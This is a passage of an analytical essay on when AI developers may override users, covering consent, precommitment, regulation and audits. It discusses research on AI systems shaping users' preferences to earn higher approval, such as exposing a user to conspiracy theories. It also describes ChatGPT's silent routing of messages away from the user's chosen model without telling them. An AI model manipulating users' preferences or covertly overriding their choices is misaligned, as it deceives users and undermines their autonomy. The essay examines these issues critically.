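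They could also look at how a user decides. Suppose the user who wrote the furious email says, "I know this may cost me the job, and I have another offer." That reply shows the user has understood and weighed the likely consequence. A classifier that detects angry messages sent late at night would still flag the email, because its output is based on what the user chose and when.

Applying the Act's impairment requirement to AI developers would make overrides harder to justify. Daniel is tired, fond of his novel and bad at stopping, but these are ordinary conditions, and on the facts given he would keep his right to decide under the Act. His late nights could still count as distorted under Christman's or Brandt's test. A developer who relies on those tests is therefore claiming more power over healthy adults than a hospital has over its patients.

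AI developers mostly can't copy the medical procedure, because it lets a clinician meet the patient, return the next day and talk to the family, while a chatbot usually has only text, which may be from a novel. The number of cases is another obstacle. Anthropic's study found severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 333,000 such cases daily. A clinician spending ten minutes on each could review 48 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need nearly 7,000 clinicians on duty every day just to read them.

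A developer could reasonably argue that delaying an email is trivial next to refusing dialysis and doesn't require a hearing before a judge. But when so little is at stake, the developer also has a weaker case for interfering, and asking the user is usually enough.

Accountability is harder to reproduce. Anthropic's constitution says it wants Claude to use judgement as experienced senior professionals do. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, object that people trust such professionals partly because they can lose their licences, their jobs or a lawsuit, and that Claude can lose none of these. Their claim that no liability attaches goes too far, since a company can be sued over its model. But a lawsuit against a company after a death is much less precise than a professional body's review of how a particular doctor reached a particular decision.

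### Experts who advise the company

A company can hire clinicians to comment on its product rather than to examine its users. OpenAI has a council of eight researchers and experts on wellbeing and AI. In January 2026 it briefed them on a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT have erotic conversations with adults. The members objected unanimously, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

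These objections need different defences. Keeping minors out protects people the law doesn't presume capable of making such choices, though the Journal reported that OpenAI's age-checking system had at one point classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. Fear of dependence among adults is a paternalistic reason for denying them something they have asked for. The advisers may be right about the danger, but they were predicting how a large population would react without having examined any of the people concerned.

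OpenAI chose the council's members, and they still opposed the feature, so a company's appointees don't always agree with it. But they could only advise. OpenAI delayed the feature and limited it to text but did not abandon it, according to the Greek magazine LiFO, which drew on the Journal's account. Sam Altman had already argued publicly that the company should treat adults as adults. A veto would have given the council more influence, but it would also have let eight people whom no user had chosen decide what every adult user could have.

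### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them online. The organisers turned the statements with wide support into a public constitution, roughly half of which overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well as the other model on language and mathematics.

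The experiment showed that a company can train a model on rules written by outsiders, but it did not transfer any authority to them. The organisers removed and merged statements, and Anthropic did not replace its own constitution with the public's. The company later adopted one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, for its Claude 3 models.

Before its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI had also run pilot studies in which, it says, about 1,000 people each reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The participants in its collective alignment survey that August came originally from more than 50 countries and varied in age, gender, education and use of AI. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary summary, puts their agreement with the Model Spec at 80 per cent and mentions changes to the guidelines on political content. OpenAI has since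 described collective alignment as one of several ways it gathers feedback. It kept the final say over which disagreements would change the Model Spec.

Panels like these can help with general questions, such as whether an assistant should warn people before they send an angry message. They are less suited to judging anyone's private life. If 80 per cent of a panel thought companion chatbots were unhealthy, Ruth could still ask why their opinion should decide how she spends her evenings. A survey also collects quick answers unless the organisers give participants time to think and show them opposing arguments.

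Anthropic drew on a much smaller group for Claude's 2026 constitution. Wimmer and colleagues counted 17 outside commenters, all based in the United States or Europe as far as they could tell, and found no human rights expert among them. They relied on public profiles, so some details may be wrong. They recommend tying the document's ethical terms to human rights law. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the 2023 constitution cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the words "human rights" never appear in the new one. A human rights standard would at least come from outside the company, but it is too general to settle whether to hold an email overnight.

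### Laws that limit what developers do

A legislature that can't know individual users can still regulate how companies treat them. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. Under the Act's definition of distortion, the technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Regulators and courts apply that definition, and developers must avoid such techniques or face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

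This approach doesn't require a developer to diagnose anyone. In Ruth's case, a regulator could assess the effect of the scripted farewells by comparing her nights with those of users who never receive them. The complaint would probably fail under the harm requirement, since a few lost hours of sleep may not be significant enough. The same requirement would protect the developer that made Daniel's replies duller after midnight. That technique is covert and changes his behaviour, but the ban doesn't cover manipulation that leaves people better off, so it wouldn't apply if he sleeps better.

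California began by regulating disclosure and crisis response. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, and must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law doesn't define dependence or require operators to look for it. Its exemptions, reproduced by the law firm Sidley, cover some productivity tools, video-game characters and voice-activated speakers.

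The state has since gone further for children. Adam's Law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. It became law on 10 September 2026, and its duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). Operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* adds that they can be liable for failing to take reasonable measures against excessive flattery and against manipulative replies that tend to foster reliance and isolate children from friends and family. Only parents will be able to change certain default settings, including time limits.

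An earlier version of the bill shows how a legislature might define distortion. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the bill as it stood on 25 June. Under that version, a reply was sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. It was excessively sycophantic if it would probably contribute substantially to "subverting or impairing the user's autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". That phrase closely follows California's existing definition of a *dark pattern*, a deceptive interface design, so courts would have a related definition to work from, though they would still have to decide when agreeing with a fourteen-year-old impairs her autonomy.

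The bill's history suggests that legislatures may not be fully independent of developers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill built on the framework of a ballot measure that OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media had introduced together and then dropped. A coalition of child-safety advocates and other groups had criticised both the measure's content and the way it was proposed. A developer that helps to draft the rules can influence which harms they mention, although its involvement doesn't make a law bad and it can contribute knowledge of its products.

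### China's duty to detect dependence

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, do require companies to judge their users. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and customer service are exempt unless they offer such interaction, so the rules would cover Ruth's companion but probably not Daniel's writing assistant. Events abroad partly prompted the draft. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the American Character.ai case came up often in Chinese policy discussions, and that an influential Chinese safety framework had already listed addiction to such products as a risk.

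*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, sets out two kinds of duty, one of which concerns the company's own conduct. The company may not make replacing social contact or inducing addiction a goal of the service, or cater to users so much that it induces emotional dependence and damages their real relationships. When a user asks to leave, it must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them. That last rule could end Ruth's farewells without anyone deciding whether her affection for the chatbot is authentic.

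Other duties depend on the user's condition. If a provider finds that a user tends towards excessive dependence or addiction, it must show a conspicuous reminder, such as a pop-up, that the replies come from an AI. The Measures don't define dependence, so the first judgement falls to the provider, which profits from the user's attention, subject to supervision. Discussing Anthropic's constitution, Mor and colleagues explain that precise rules give power to those who write them, while broad standards often pass it to those who apply them. China's Measures contain both, since "excessive dependence" is a broad standard and the separate requirement to show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use is a precise rule.

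A pop-up is only advice, which a user can ignore, but a provider has heavier duties in an emergency. If it finds that a user is threatening suicide or suffering a major financial loss, it must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The article refers to protecting privacy but states no exception for an adult who objects. If a man tells his AI companion that he has lost his savings on shares and asks it not to tell his wife, the company could still call her.

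Critics in China have also found the concepts too loose. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, recommend defining core terms with a general description and a list of examples. They also want mental state to be considered when identifying vulnerable users, since the Measures identify them mainly by age. This would protect a distressed forty-year-old better than an age limit does, but companies would have to infer even more about everyone's mental health.

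*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a Chinese paper, compares the draft with laws in New York and California. It describes the American approach as letting users decide what form artificial intimacy should take, with the law intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and builds social values into the product. The two approaches differed more before Adam's Law, which regulates flattery as well as emergencies, though only for children.

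Those social values include political ones. The article that forbids inducing dependence also forbids content that promotes "historical nihilism" or violates socialist core values, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A regulator that is independent of the developer can still have its own reasons to control what users talk about. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quotes a law dean, Chen Liang, who expects the Measures to move companies away from maximising engagement. The fines alone seem unlikely to do this, since they are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a provider to suspend its service.

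### Courts and auditors

Courts can look closely at one person's case and hear both sides, but usually only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. Daniel can't sue over dull replies that he blames on his novel. Even when users do notice, a developer that fears lawsuits has more reason to intervene too often than too seldom. SB 243 lets someone injured by a violation recover at least $1,000 for each one, but the law's duties are to protect users, and none forbids overriding them needlessly. A family whose child died has an obvious claim, while a healthy adult locked out for a night has lost very little that a court could value.

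Auditors can examine many cases before anyone sues. Adam's Law requires independent audits of operators' compliance, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, which gives auditors a strong reason to be honest. CalMatters notes that the state's Attorney General can obtain a report for cause but must keep it confidential, so the reports won't help parents compare products. The June version would have sent the Attorney General every report and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data.

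Outside scrutiny is useful but difficult, as a test published in October 2026 by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute shows. According to the Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, researchers posing as teenagers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. On more than twelve newly created accounts, they held conversations of as long as an hour about eating disorders, self-harm or suicide, and only a handful of alerts reached the accounts registered to parents. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before its parental controls were fully active. An outsider can't easily settle that dispute, because OpenAI holds the records of when each control was switched on.

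The institute also has competing ties that limit its independence. The OpenAI Foundation provides part of its funding, though the institute says OpenAI checked a draft only for factual accuracy and had no say over the findings. Common Sense Media also sponsored Adam's Law, which the report used as a yardstick. The failures in the report are cases where help didn't arrive, but an audit of overrides would also need to count unneeded interventions. Testers could, for instance, write a sad short story or calmly confirm an angry email, and record how often the system intervened anyway.

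## Obtaining consent to be overridden

An assistant that holds a confirmed email overnight overrides the user's latest wish, but it isn't being paternalistic if the user had agreed to the delay, because paternalism in Gerald Dworkin's sense is interference without consent. An auditor who finds such a delay therefore has to check whether the user agreed to it. Because consent is a useful defence, developers have a motive to find it even where users would be surprised to learn they had given it. Developers can look for it in the terms of service, a setting the user switched on, an earlier instruction, a guess at what the user would say if informed, or the user's gratitude afterwards.

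### Accepting the terms

Suppose that when Daniel opened his account with a writing assistant, he clicked "accept" on a clause under which the company "may adjust the service to support your wellbeing". Read literally, the clause allows the company to lock him out at midnight, make the replies dull until he gives up, and rewrite an email before it reaches his manager. The clause is so broad that he couldn't have known from reading it to expect any of these.

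Accepting terms of service authorises some restrictions. If the terms cap monthly messages, Daniel can't complain that the company wronged him when he reaches the cap. But a patient who signs a hospital's admission form hasn't agreed to an operation, so the surgeon still has to ask for consent.

Hardly anyone reads terms of service, and a company could fairly argue that no online business could operate if unread terms bound nobody. A court might well enforce the clause, but that wouldn't establish that Daniel agreed to let someone overrule him. He couldn't refuse that clause and keep the rest, so his click mainly shows that he wanted the assistant. A reasonable test of consent is whether a user could have predicted the particular intervention from what the company showed them.

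### Switching on a mode

A separate, optional mode passes that test more easily. In August 2026 Ashton Anderson and three colleagues published *Position*, which argues that companies should offer at least one widely available mode that users can choose, designed for their long-term wellbeing rather than their approval of the next reply. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Answering "They're probably just busy" is kind once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation.

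Users would pick a mode for the assistant. As a *concierge*, it does what they ask; as a *collaborator*, it thinks the problem through with them; and as a *coach*, it challenges them. When it objects as a coach, it would have to give a brief reason based on the user's stated goals or the evidence. The assistant could also point out patterns, such as lost sleep or growing distress, and ask whether the user wants a different mode. The user could overrule any objection, change the goal or leave the mode.

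A user who chooses the coach therefore agrees to unwelcome advice, but not to being overridden. If Daniel picks it, he can't fairly complain when the assistant tells him at midnight that he has work in the morning, but he can if it then ends the session, because he was promised in the description that the final decision would be his. A company could offer a stricter mode that ends sessions, and a user who switched it on after reading a plain description would have agreed to that.

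People may well want choices of this kind. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study in which 305 participants considered 23 everyday scenarios with assistants that took varying amounts of initiative. Participants broadly accepted what the study calls soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action. That contrast suggests that "soft" here means gentle, whereas for Feinberg it means interfering only with choices that aren't voluntary enough. So the result doesn't show that people accept his principle.

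The participants resisted fully autonomous actions but didn't always think these actions reduced their autonomy. They may have objected for other reasons, such as the risk of mistakes. If so, a developer who asked only "did you feel in control?" would miss some of the actions that people don't want. Broad acceptance among 305 people also doesn't mean that the next user consents, since that user might have refused.

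A companion study, *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), found that 272 participants judging 23 everyday scenarios most often chose to delegate part of a task. The study was exploratory, but it counts against giving users a single switch that delegates everything. Someone may want an assistant to fill a shopping basket but stop before paying.

Anderson and colleagues admit that letting users opt in "does not remove all paternalism", since defaults, labels and the framing of the interface can still steer them. They want auditors to examine these choices as well. The label "wellbeing mode", for example, makes declining the feature sound like declining to be well. Fewer people might choose the same feature if it were called "argue with me". More might use it if the company switched it on for new accounts, but a user who left it on might never have opened the menu.

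### Ulysses and the lava cake

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be let go. He begs, they tighten the ropes, and the ship sails past. An instruction telling others to resist one's own later wish is a *precommitment*.

The crew had unusually good grounds for ignoring Ulysses's plea. He had foreseen it and told them how to respond. Giving in would probably have killed him, while the ropes only made him uncomfortable for an hour. The crew gained nothing by keeping him tied up, and the song couldn't affect their judgement because they couldn't hear it. His order also had a natural end, so it wouldn't have justified keeping him on the mast all the way home to Ithaca.

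Mowshowitz describes a version of this problem from OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec. A user tells the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, a later command replaces an earlier one from the same person. The assistant orders the cake if the user says to do so "even though I told you not to", but checks first if they just ask for it. Clubic adds that the assistant should ask one simple question and place the order once the user confirms the exception. It shouldn't ask about cupcakes for the user's child's class, because they aren't the impulse the user was worried about.

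The question is useful to a user who has forgotten the rule. It is much less useful to one who remembers the rule and wants the cake anyway, and the rule was presumably meant for that user. Someone who gives in every Friday will soon type "even though I told you not to" without thinking.

Under OpenAI's approach, a user can cancel a rule they set earlier by explicitly saying they want to override it. Mowshowitz calls this a valid option but wants a firmer way to "tie yourself to the mast". He thinks users should be able to lock themselves out of cancelling a rule, or at least make cancelling it considerably harder, because they asked for help knowing they would be tempted to cancel.

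If a user's earlier instruction can override their explicit cancellation of it, however, someone has to decide that the earlier self speaks for the user. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) begin *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with a similar case. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Carroll and colleagues say it may be unclear whether the assistant should respect her original preference or the autonomy of "current Alice".

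A user's earlier preference isn't always the more sensible one, as Alice's seems to be. Suppose a user with an eating disorder tells an assistant to refuse any request for a meal over 300 calories. Three weeks later, after starting treatment, they ask for a proper dinner. If the assistant always follows the earlier instruction, it enforces a restriction that came from the illness. If it follows the healthier wish, the developer has to decide which wish is healthier, and the user's precommitment no longer determines what the assistant does.

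OpenAI's rule also favors one version of the user, the one who most recently gave a clear instruction. A developer can apply it without judging anyone's health or character. Releasing a user too easily from a restriction does little harm if the restriction is on dessert, but a gambler released from a betting limit may lose the rent. Mowshowitz's proposal is strongest in cases like the gambler's, provided the user wrote the restriction and knew how hard it would be to undo.

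A developer should also hesitate to treat ordinary remarks as precommitments. When Daniel expresses regret at breakfast, for example, he isn't asking to be locked out that night.

### A waiting period that the user sets

One compromise is a delay. The user decides in advance how long the assistant must wait before acting on a cancellation, and the later self gets its way if it still wants the same thing when the time is up. For the lava cake, the design could work like this:

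1. The user writes the rule, for example "no desserts for me after nine in the evening", and chooses a wait of thirty minutes.
2. The assistant repeats the rule back with a case it covers and a case it doesn't, such as the cupcakes, and the user confirms.
3. At 9.40 the user asks for a lava cake despite the rule. The assistant says that it can order at 10.10, and doesn't argue.
4. At 10.10 it asks once whether the user still wants the cake. A "yes" settles the matter.
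5. Any change to the rule, whether stricter or looser, takes effect only after the same thirty minutes.
6. The rule lapses after a month unless the user renews it.

The fifth step prevents users from shortening or lengthening the wait immediately. Without it, a user would shorten the wait at 9.41, and someone disgusted with themselves after a large dinner could impose a wait of a year. The sixth step limits how long a bad rule can last, just as passing the island ended Ulysses's restraint.

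The length of the wait involves a trade-off. Suppose the user makes twenty such requests a month. Fourteen are cravings, and half of the remaining cravings fade every fifteen minutes. The other six are wishes that the user has thought about and won't drop, such as a cake for a friend's visit.

| Wait | Cravings that outlast it | Total delay to the six considered orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | None |
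| 15 minutes | 7 | 1.5 hours |
| 30 minutes | 3.5 | 3 hours |
| 60 minutes | About 0.9 | 6 hours |

Lengthening the wait from thirty minutes to sixty prevents about two and a half more cakes a month and adds three hours of waiting. Only the user can say whether that is worthwhile. They can find out by trying one length of wait for a month and then changing it.

The assistant never has to decide which requests are cravings, because it treats all twenty the same way. The design still gives the user's earlier preference priority over the later one for half an hour, but the user agreed to that priority, knew how long it would last and can withdraw it. The same arrangement would work for angry emails, with a delay until eight in the morning.

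Emergencies are harder to handle, because a person with diabetes whose blood sugar is dangerously low may need something sweet immediately. An assistant can't check this, so it should accept the claim. A user desperate for cake could lie, but an unnecessary dessert does far less harm than refusing someone who could die. The user can also get around the waiting period by ringing the restaurant. The waiting period makes giving in slower but doesn't prevent it, so someone who needs a stronger barrier will have to find it outside the app, for instance by asking a friend to hold their bank card.

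### What an informed user would have agreed to

A developer without actual consent may say that the user would have agreed if they had understood the situation. Such a prediction can guide a decision that somebody must make before the person can answer, as with an unconscious patient or a sleeping traveller.

Hypothetical consent isn't a kind of consent. A shop can't bill Daniel for a coat just because he would have bought it if he had known about the sale. Until he buys the coat, the decision is still his, and he may spend the money on something he likes less.

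A developer who believes that an awake user would agree if informed can inform the user and ask. If the user says yes, the developer has actual consent and no longer needs hypothetical consent. If the user says no, the developer can maintain the claim only by adding conditions, such as that the user also be rested, patient and less proud, and each added condition makes the imagined user more likely to agree but less like the real one.

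The choice of conditions also needs a defence. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) discuss the "idealized" preferences that people are supposed to have after rational reflection, with full information, no pressure and plenty of time. They point out that these requirements are themselves *meta-preferences*, or preferences about which preferences to have or follow. Some people feel that their true wishes emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. A man who proposed marriage on a beach at sunset, for example, might not accept that calm analysis would have shown him what he really wanted.

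Their point is convincing where a developer chooses the conditions for everyone. It is less convincing for plain facts, because very few people have a settled preference for not knowing that a bridge is damaged. A developer can therefore more safely claim that a user would want to know something than claim what the user would do once they knew it.

### Approval that the system helped to produce

If the user is delighted afterwards, their approval can amount to forgiving the developer, and if they add "do that again next time", it authorises the next occasion. But the assistant acted before the user approved, so it can't have acted with their permission.

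Developers are more likely to offer approval as evidence that the intervention was good for the user. That evidence is weaker if users would also have approved of an intervention that harmed them. Suppose an observer thinks an intervention is equally likely to have helped or harmed someone. If 90 per cent of the people it helped would approve, and 20 per cent of those it harmed, then approval raises the chance that it helped to about 82 per cent. But if the system also changes what people care about, so that 95 per cent approve whether it helped or harmed them, the chance stays at 50 per cent, even if the approval is sincere.

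Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical framework for such cases. The usual model of an AI agent scores every outcome with a single fixed reward function. In their framework, a person's reward function depends on that person's cognitive state (preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the system's actions can change. The same person can then score the same action differently at different times, so the designer has to choose which scores count.

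Return to Alice and give her two periods with the assistant. In each period it can either remind her about her health or soothe her worries about it. She starts out concerned. If the assistant soothes her in the first period, she is unconcerned in the second, and otherwise she stays as she is. These scores are invented for illustration:

| Action | Score from concerned Alice | Score from unconcerned Alice |
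|---|---|---|
| Remind | 2 | 0 |
| Soothe | −1 | 6 |

Reminding her twice gives a total satisfaction of 2 + 2 = 4. Soothing her twice gives −1 + 6 = 5, because she dislikes it the first time and enjoys it the second. Mixing the two actions gives a lower total, so a system that maximizes the total satisfaction she feels at the time of each action will soothe her twice.

The answer depends on which Alice does the scoring:

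| Plan | Alice as she is in each period | Alice at the start | Alice in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind twice | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Soothe twice | 5 | −2 | 12 |

If someone interviews Alice in the second period, she will give the soothing plan its highest score. Her answer is honest and she understands how she feels, but the first round of soothing changed the standard she now applies to both rounds.

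Carroll and colleagues give a starker example, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by exposing him to conspiracy theories. He scores the first exposure at −100 and later ones at 100. A system that maximises the total of the scores he gives at the time will always expose him over any span longer than two steps. They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks work roughly like this, because each click reflects the user's preference at that moment.

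Judging everything by the person's initial wishes works in Alice's case, but it would also hold people to whatever preferences they started with. If she had begun unconcerned, the assistant would soothe her forever, because she would initially have given reminders a score of zero. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

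"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, including a new one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. All eight have flaws, because some lead to influence that people would object to and the others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action.

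The numbers aren't enough to settle the matter either. Alice's scores would also fit a patient who hates the first week of physiotherapy and later values it, and most people would call that influence good. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that retelling Bob's example can make the influence seem desirable while the mathematics stays the same. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

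This creates a difficulty for the wellbeing mode, which Anderson and colleagues want developers to train on delayed outcomes, such as lower regret. In the two-period example, soothing Alice is the better strategy only because the second period counts; a system optimized for the first period alone would remind her. A mode trained to reduce regret over months could learn to give better advice, or it could learn to make people less inclined to regret things. Anderson and colleagues call for explicit limits on manipulation in training, but those limits would have to distinguish manipulation from coaching, which is also supposed to change people. According to Carroll and colleagues, training on shorter-term outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because it can create other incentives to influence users.

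### Preferences about preference change

People often have views on how they would like to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of one of its two authors, who dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recipe app that gradually got him to like them would be helping him. The same recipes might annoy someone who is content to dislike mushrooms, even though the app would have changed both people in the same way.

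Ashton and Franklin use this point to criticise technical remedies that ignore what users think of the change. One earlier proposal penalised a recommender for shifting preferences "unnaturally", and counted a shift as natural if it would have happened under random recommendations. Random recipes might never have led the mushroom-hater to like mushrooms, so the penalty could discourage the change he wanted.

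How a preference changes matters as well as the result. Franklin and colleagues call wishes about how one's own preferences form *preference-change preferences*. Someone may be happy to learn to like mushrooms by tasting them, but not by having the app hide every other recipe. Franklin and colleagues accept learning and deliberate work on one's own character as ways to change, but not manipulation or induced addiction. They also warn that a weak meta-preference, such as a vague wish to be someone who skips dessert, shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, such as wanting cake on one's birthday.

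Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change a user's preferences could first ask whether the user was comfortable with that change. They compare this with film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch it. If the company behind Ruth's companion app had evidence that people who talk to it every night tend to lose interest in meeting friends, the app could tell her so and ask whether she wants to carry on. Her agreement would authorise far more than her gratitude a year later, because she would give it before the change had affected her answer.

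It also requires more of the company than film classification does, since a classifier describes what is in a film and doesn't have to predict its effect on a particular viewer. Ashton and Franklin also identify a loophole in which a system first changes what users think about changing and then asks for permission. If the companion spent a month praising self-sufficiency before it asked Ruth, her "yes" would have the same weakness as Alice's approval.

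Asking at the outset closes that loophole, but people can misjudge what they will be glad to become. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek longs to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. If he had asked for that push, he would have reason to regret asking and little reason to complain that someone else had decided for him. His complaint would be much stronger if the assistant had predicted that he would hate the life and hadn't told him.

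## Telling users about overrides and letting them reverse them

Users can't agree in advance to every override, so they also need to find out about the ones they didn't foresee and be able to undo them. In September 2025, ChatGPT began replacing the model that some users had chosen without notifying them or letting them reverse the change.

### The silent switch of September 2025

Paying ChatGPT subscribers could choose their model, and some had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth. They then found that another model was answering some of their messages. The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model* reports that OpenAI was testing a router that sent individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a stricter model, which users identified as "gpt-5-chat-safety". The next message could go back to the chosen model. ChatGPT didn't notify users of the switch and named the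 model only if they asked.

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had announced a similar plan to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed its safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick. The example it gave was a user showing signs of "acute distress". After the complaints began, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, compared the switch to the way ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to a slower model. His statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, describes the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress.

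A person in crisis is unlikely to choose a more careful model. GPT-4o had a record of flattering people. Clubic notes that the change followed a teenager's suicide and accusations that ChatGPT had reinforced vulnerable people's delusions. If a safer model was available, OpenAI would have struggled to defend leaving such a person with the one they had picked when calmer.

Users objected both to being switched to another model and to not being told. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, reports that they couldn't turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". Others compared the routing to parental controls in a house with no children. The complaint about secrecy holds even if the router was right about every message, because users who don't know about a switch can't judge whether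 it helped them.

This was an override for users who had selected GPT-4o, at least to the extent that OpenAI acted for their good and not to protect itself from lawsuits. The case for calling it an override is weaker for users who had left ChatGPT on its automatic setting, since they had already let the system choose a model.

### What set off the router

In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, which Lex called "Nexus". OpenAI's safety router left "Distil that last reply for me" with the ordinary model but sent "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" to a stricter one. It also diverted a remark expressing simple pleasure and a question about whether Nexus and the underlying language model had different views.

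This was a small test by someone with a grievance. The two requests to distil a reply differ in both the praise and the name, so we can't tell which one mattered, and earlier messages in the conversation may also have influenced the router. Lex didn't check whether the router missed people who really were distressed, or whether the stricter model's summaries were any worse. Lex accuses OpenAI of breaking its own narrow policy, but the September announcement gave acute distress only as an example. Still, a few harmless messages are enough to show that the router reacted to more than distress, which is consistent with Turley's description.

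OpenAI changed the system within a week. It updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), and CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* (2025) reports that the sensitive parts of conversations would now go to that model. ChatGPT would still name the model only when asked. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of what the company wanted. If that figure is right, people whose messages went to the new model probably got better answers. The figure doesn't measure how often the router diverted people who were fine.

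### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI was more open about removing GPT-4o. It first removed the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement, it explained that those customers had wanted more time to move their creative work and had liked the model's warmth. It added that newer models now had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly over the newer model's colder manner, but OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February.

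The 0.1 per cent figure may understate GPT-4o's popularity among the users who could choose it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. If the percentage covers all users, it includes many who did not have that option. Even 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in early 2025 would be half a million people.

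Judged by OpenAI's stated reasons, retiring GPT-4o was a business decision, not an override. OpenAI told users the date, the reasons and what would happen to their work. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that old conversations would continue with newer models, and that business customers could keep GPT-4o inside their custom assistants until 3 April. But users had no procedure for contesting the decision and could only protest, which worked in August and failed in February.

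### What a notice should contain

Telling users which model they are using when they ask helps only those who already suspect a switch. Even they could get the wrong answer, because each switch lasted for one message and their question might have gone to a different model from the one they were asking about. An adequate notice would give users five pieces of information, most of which ChatGPT's users lacked.

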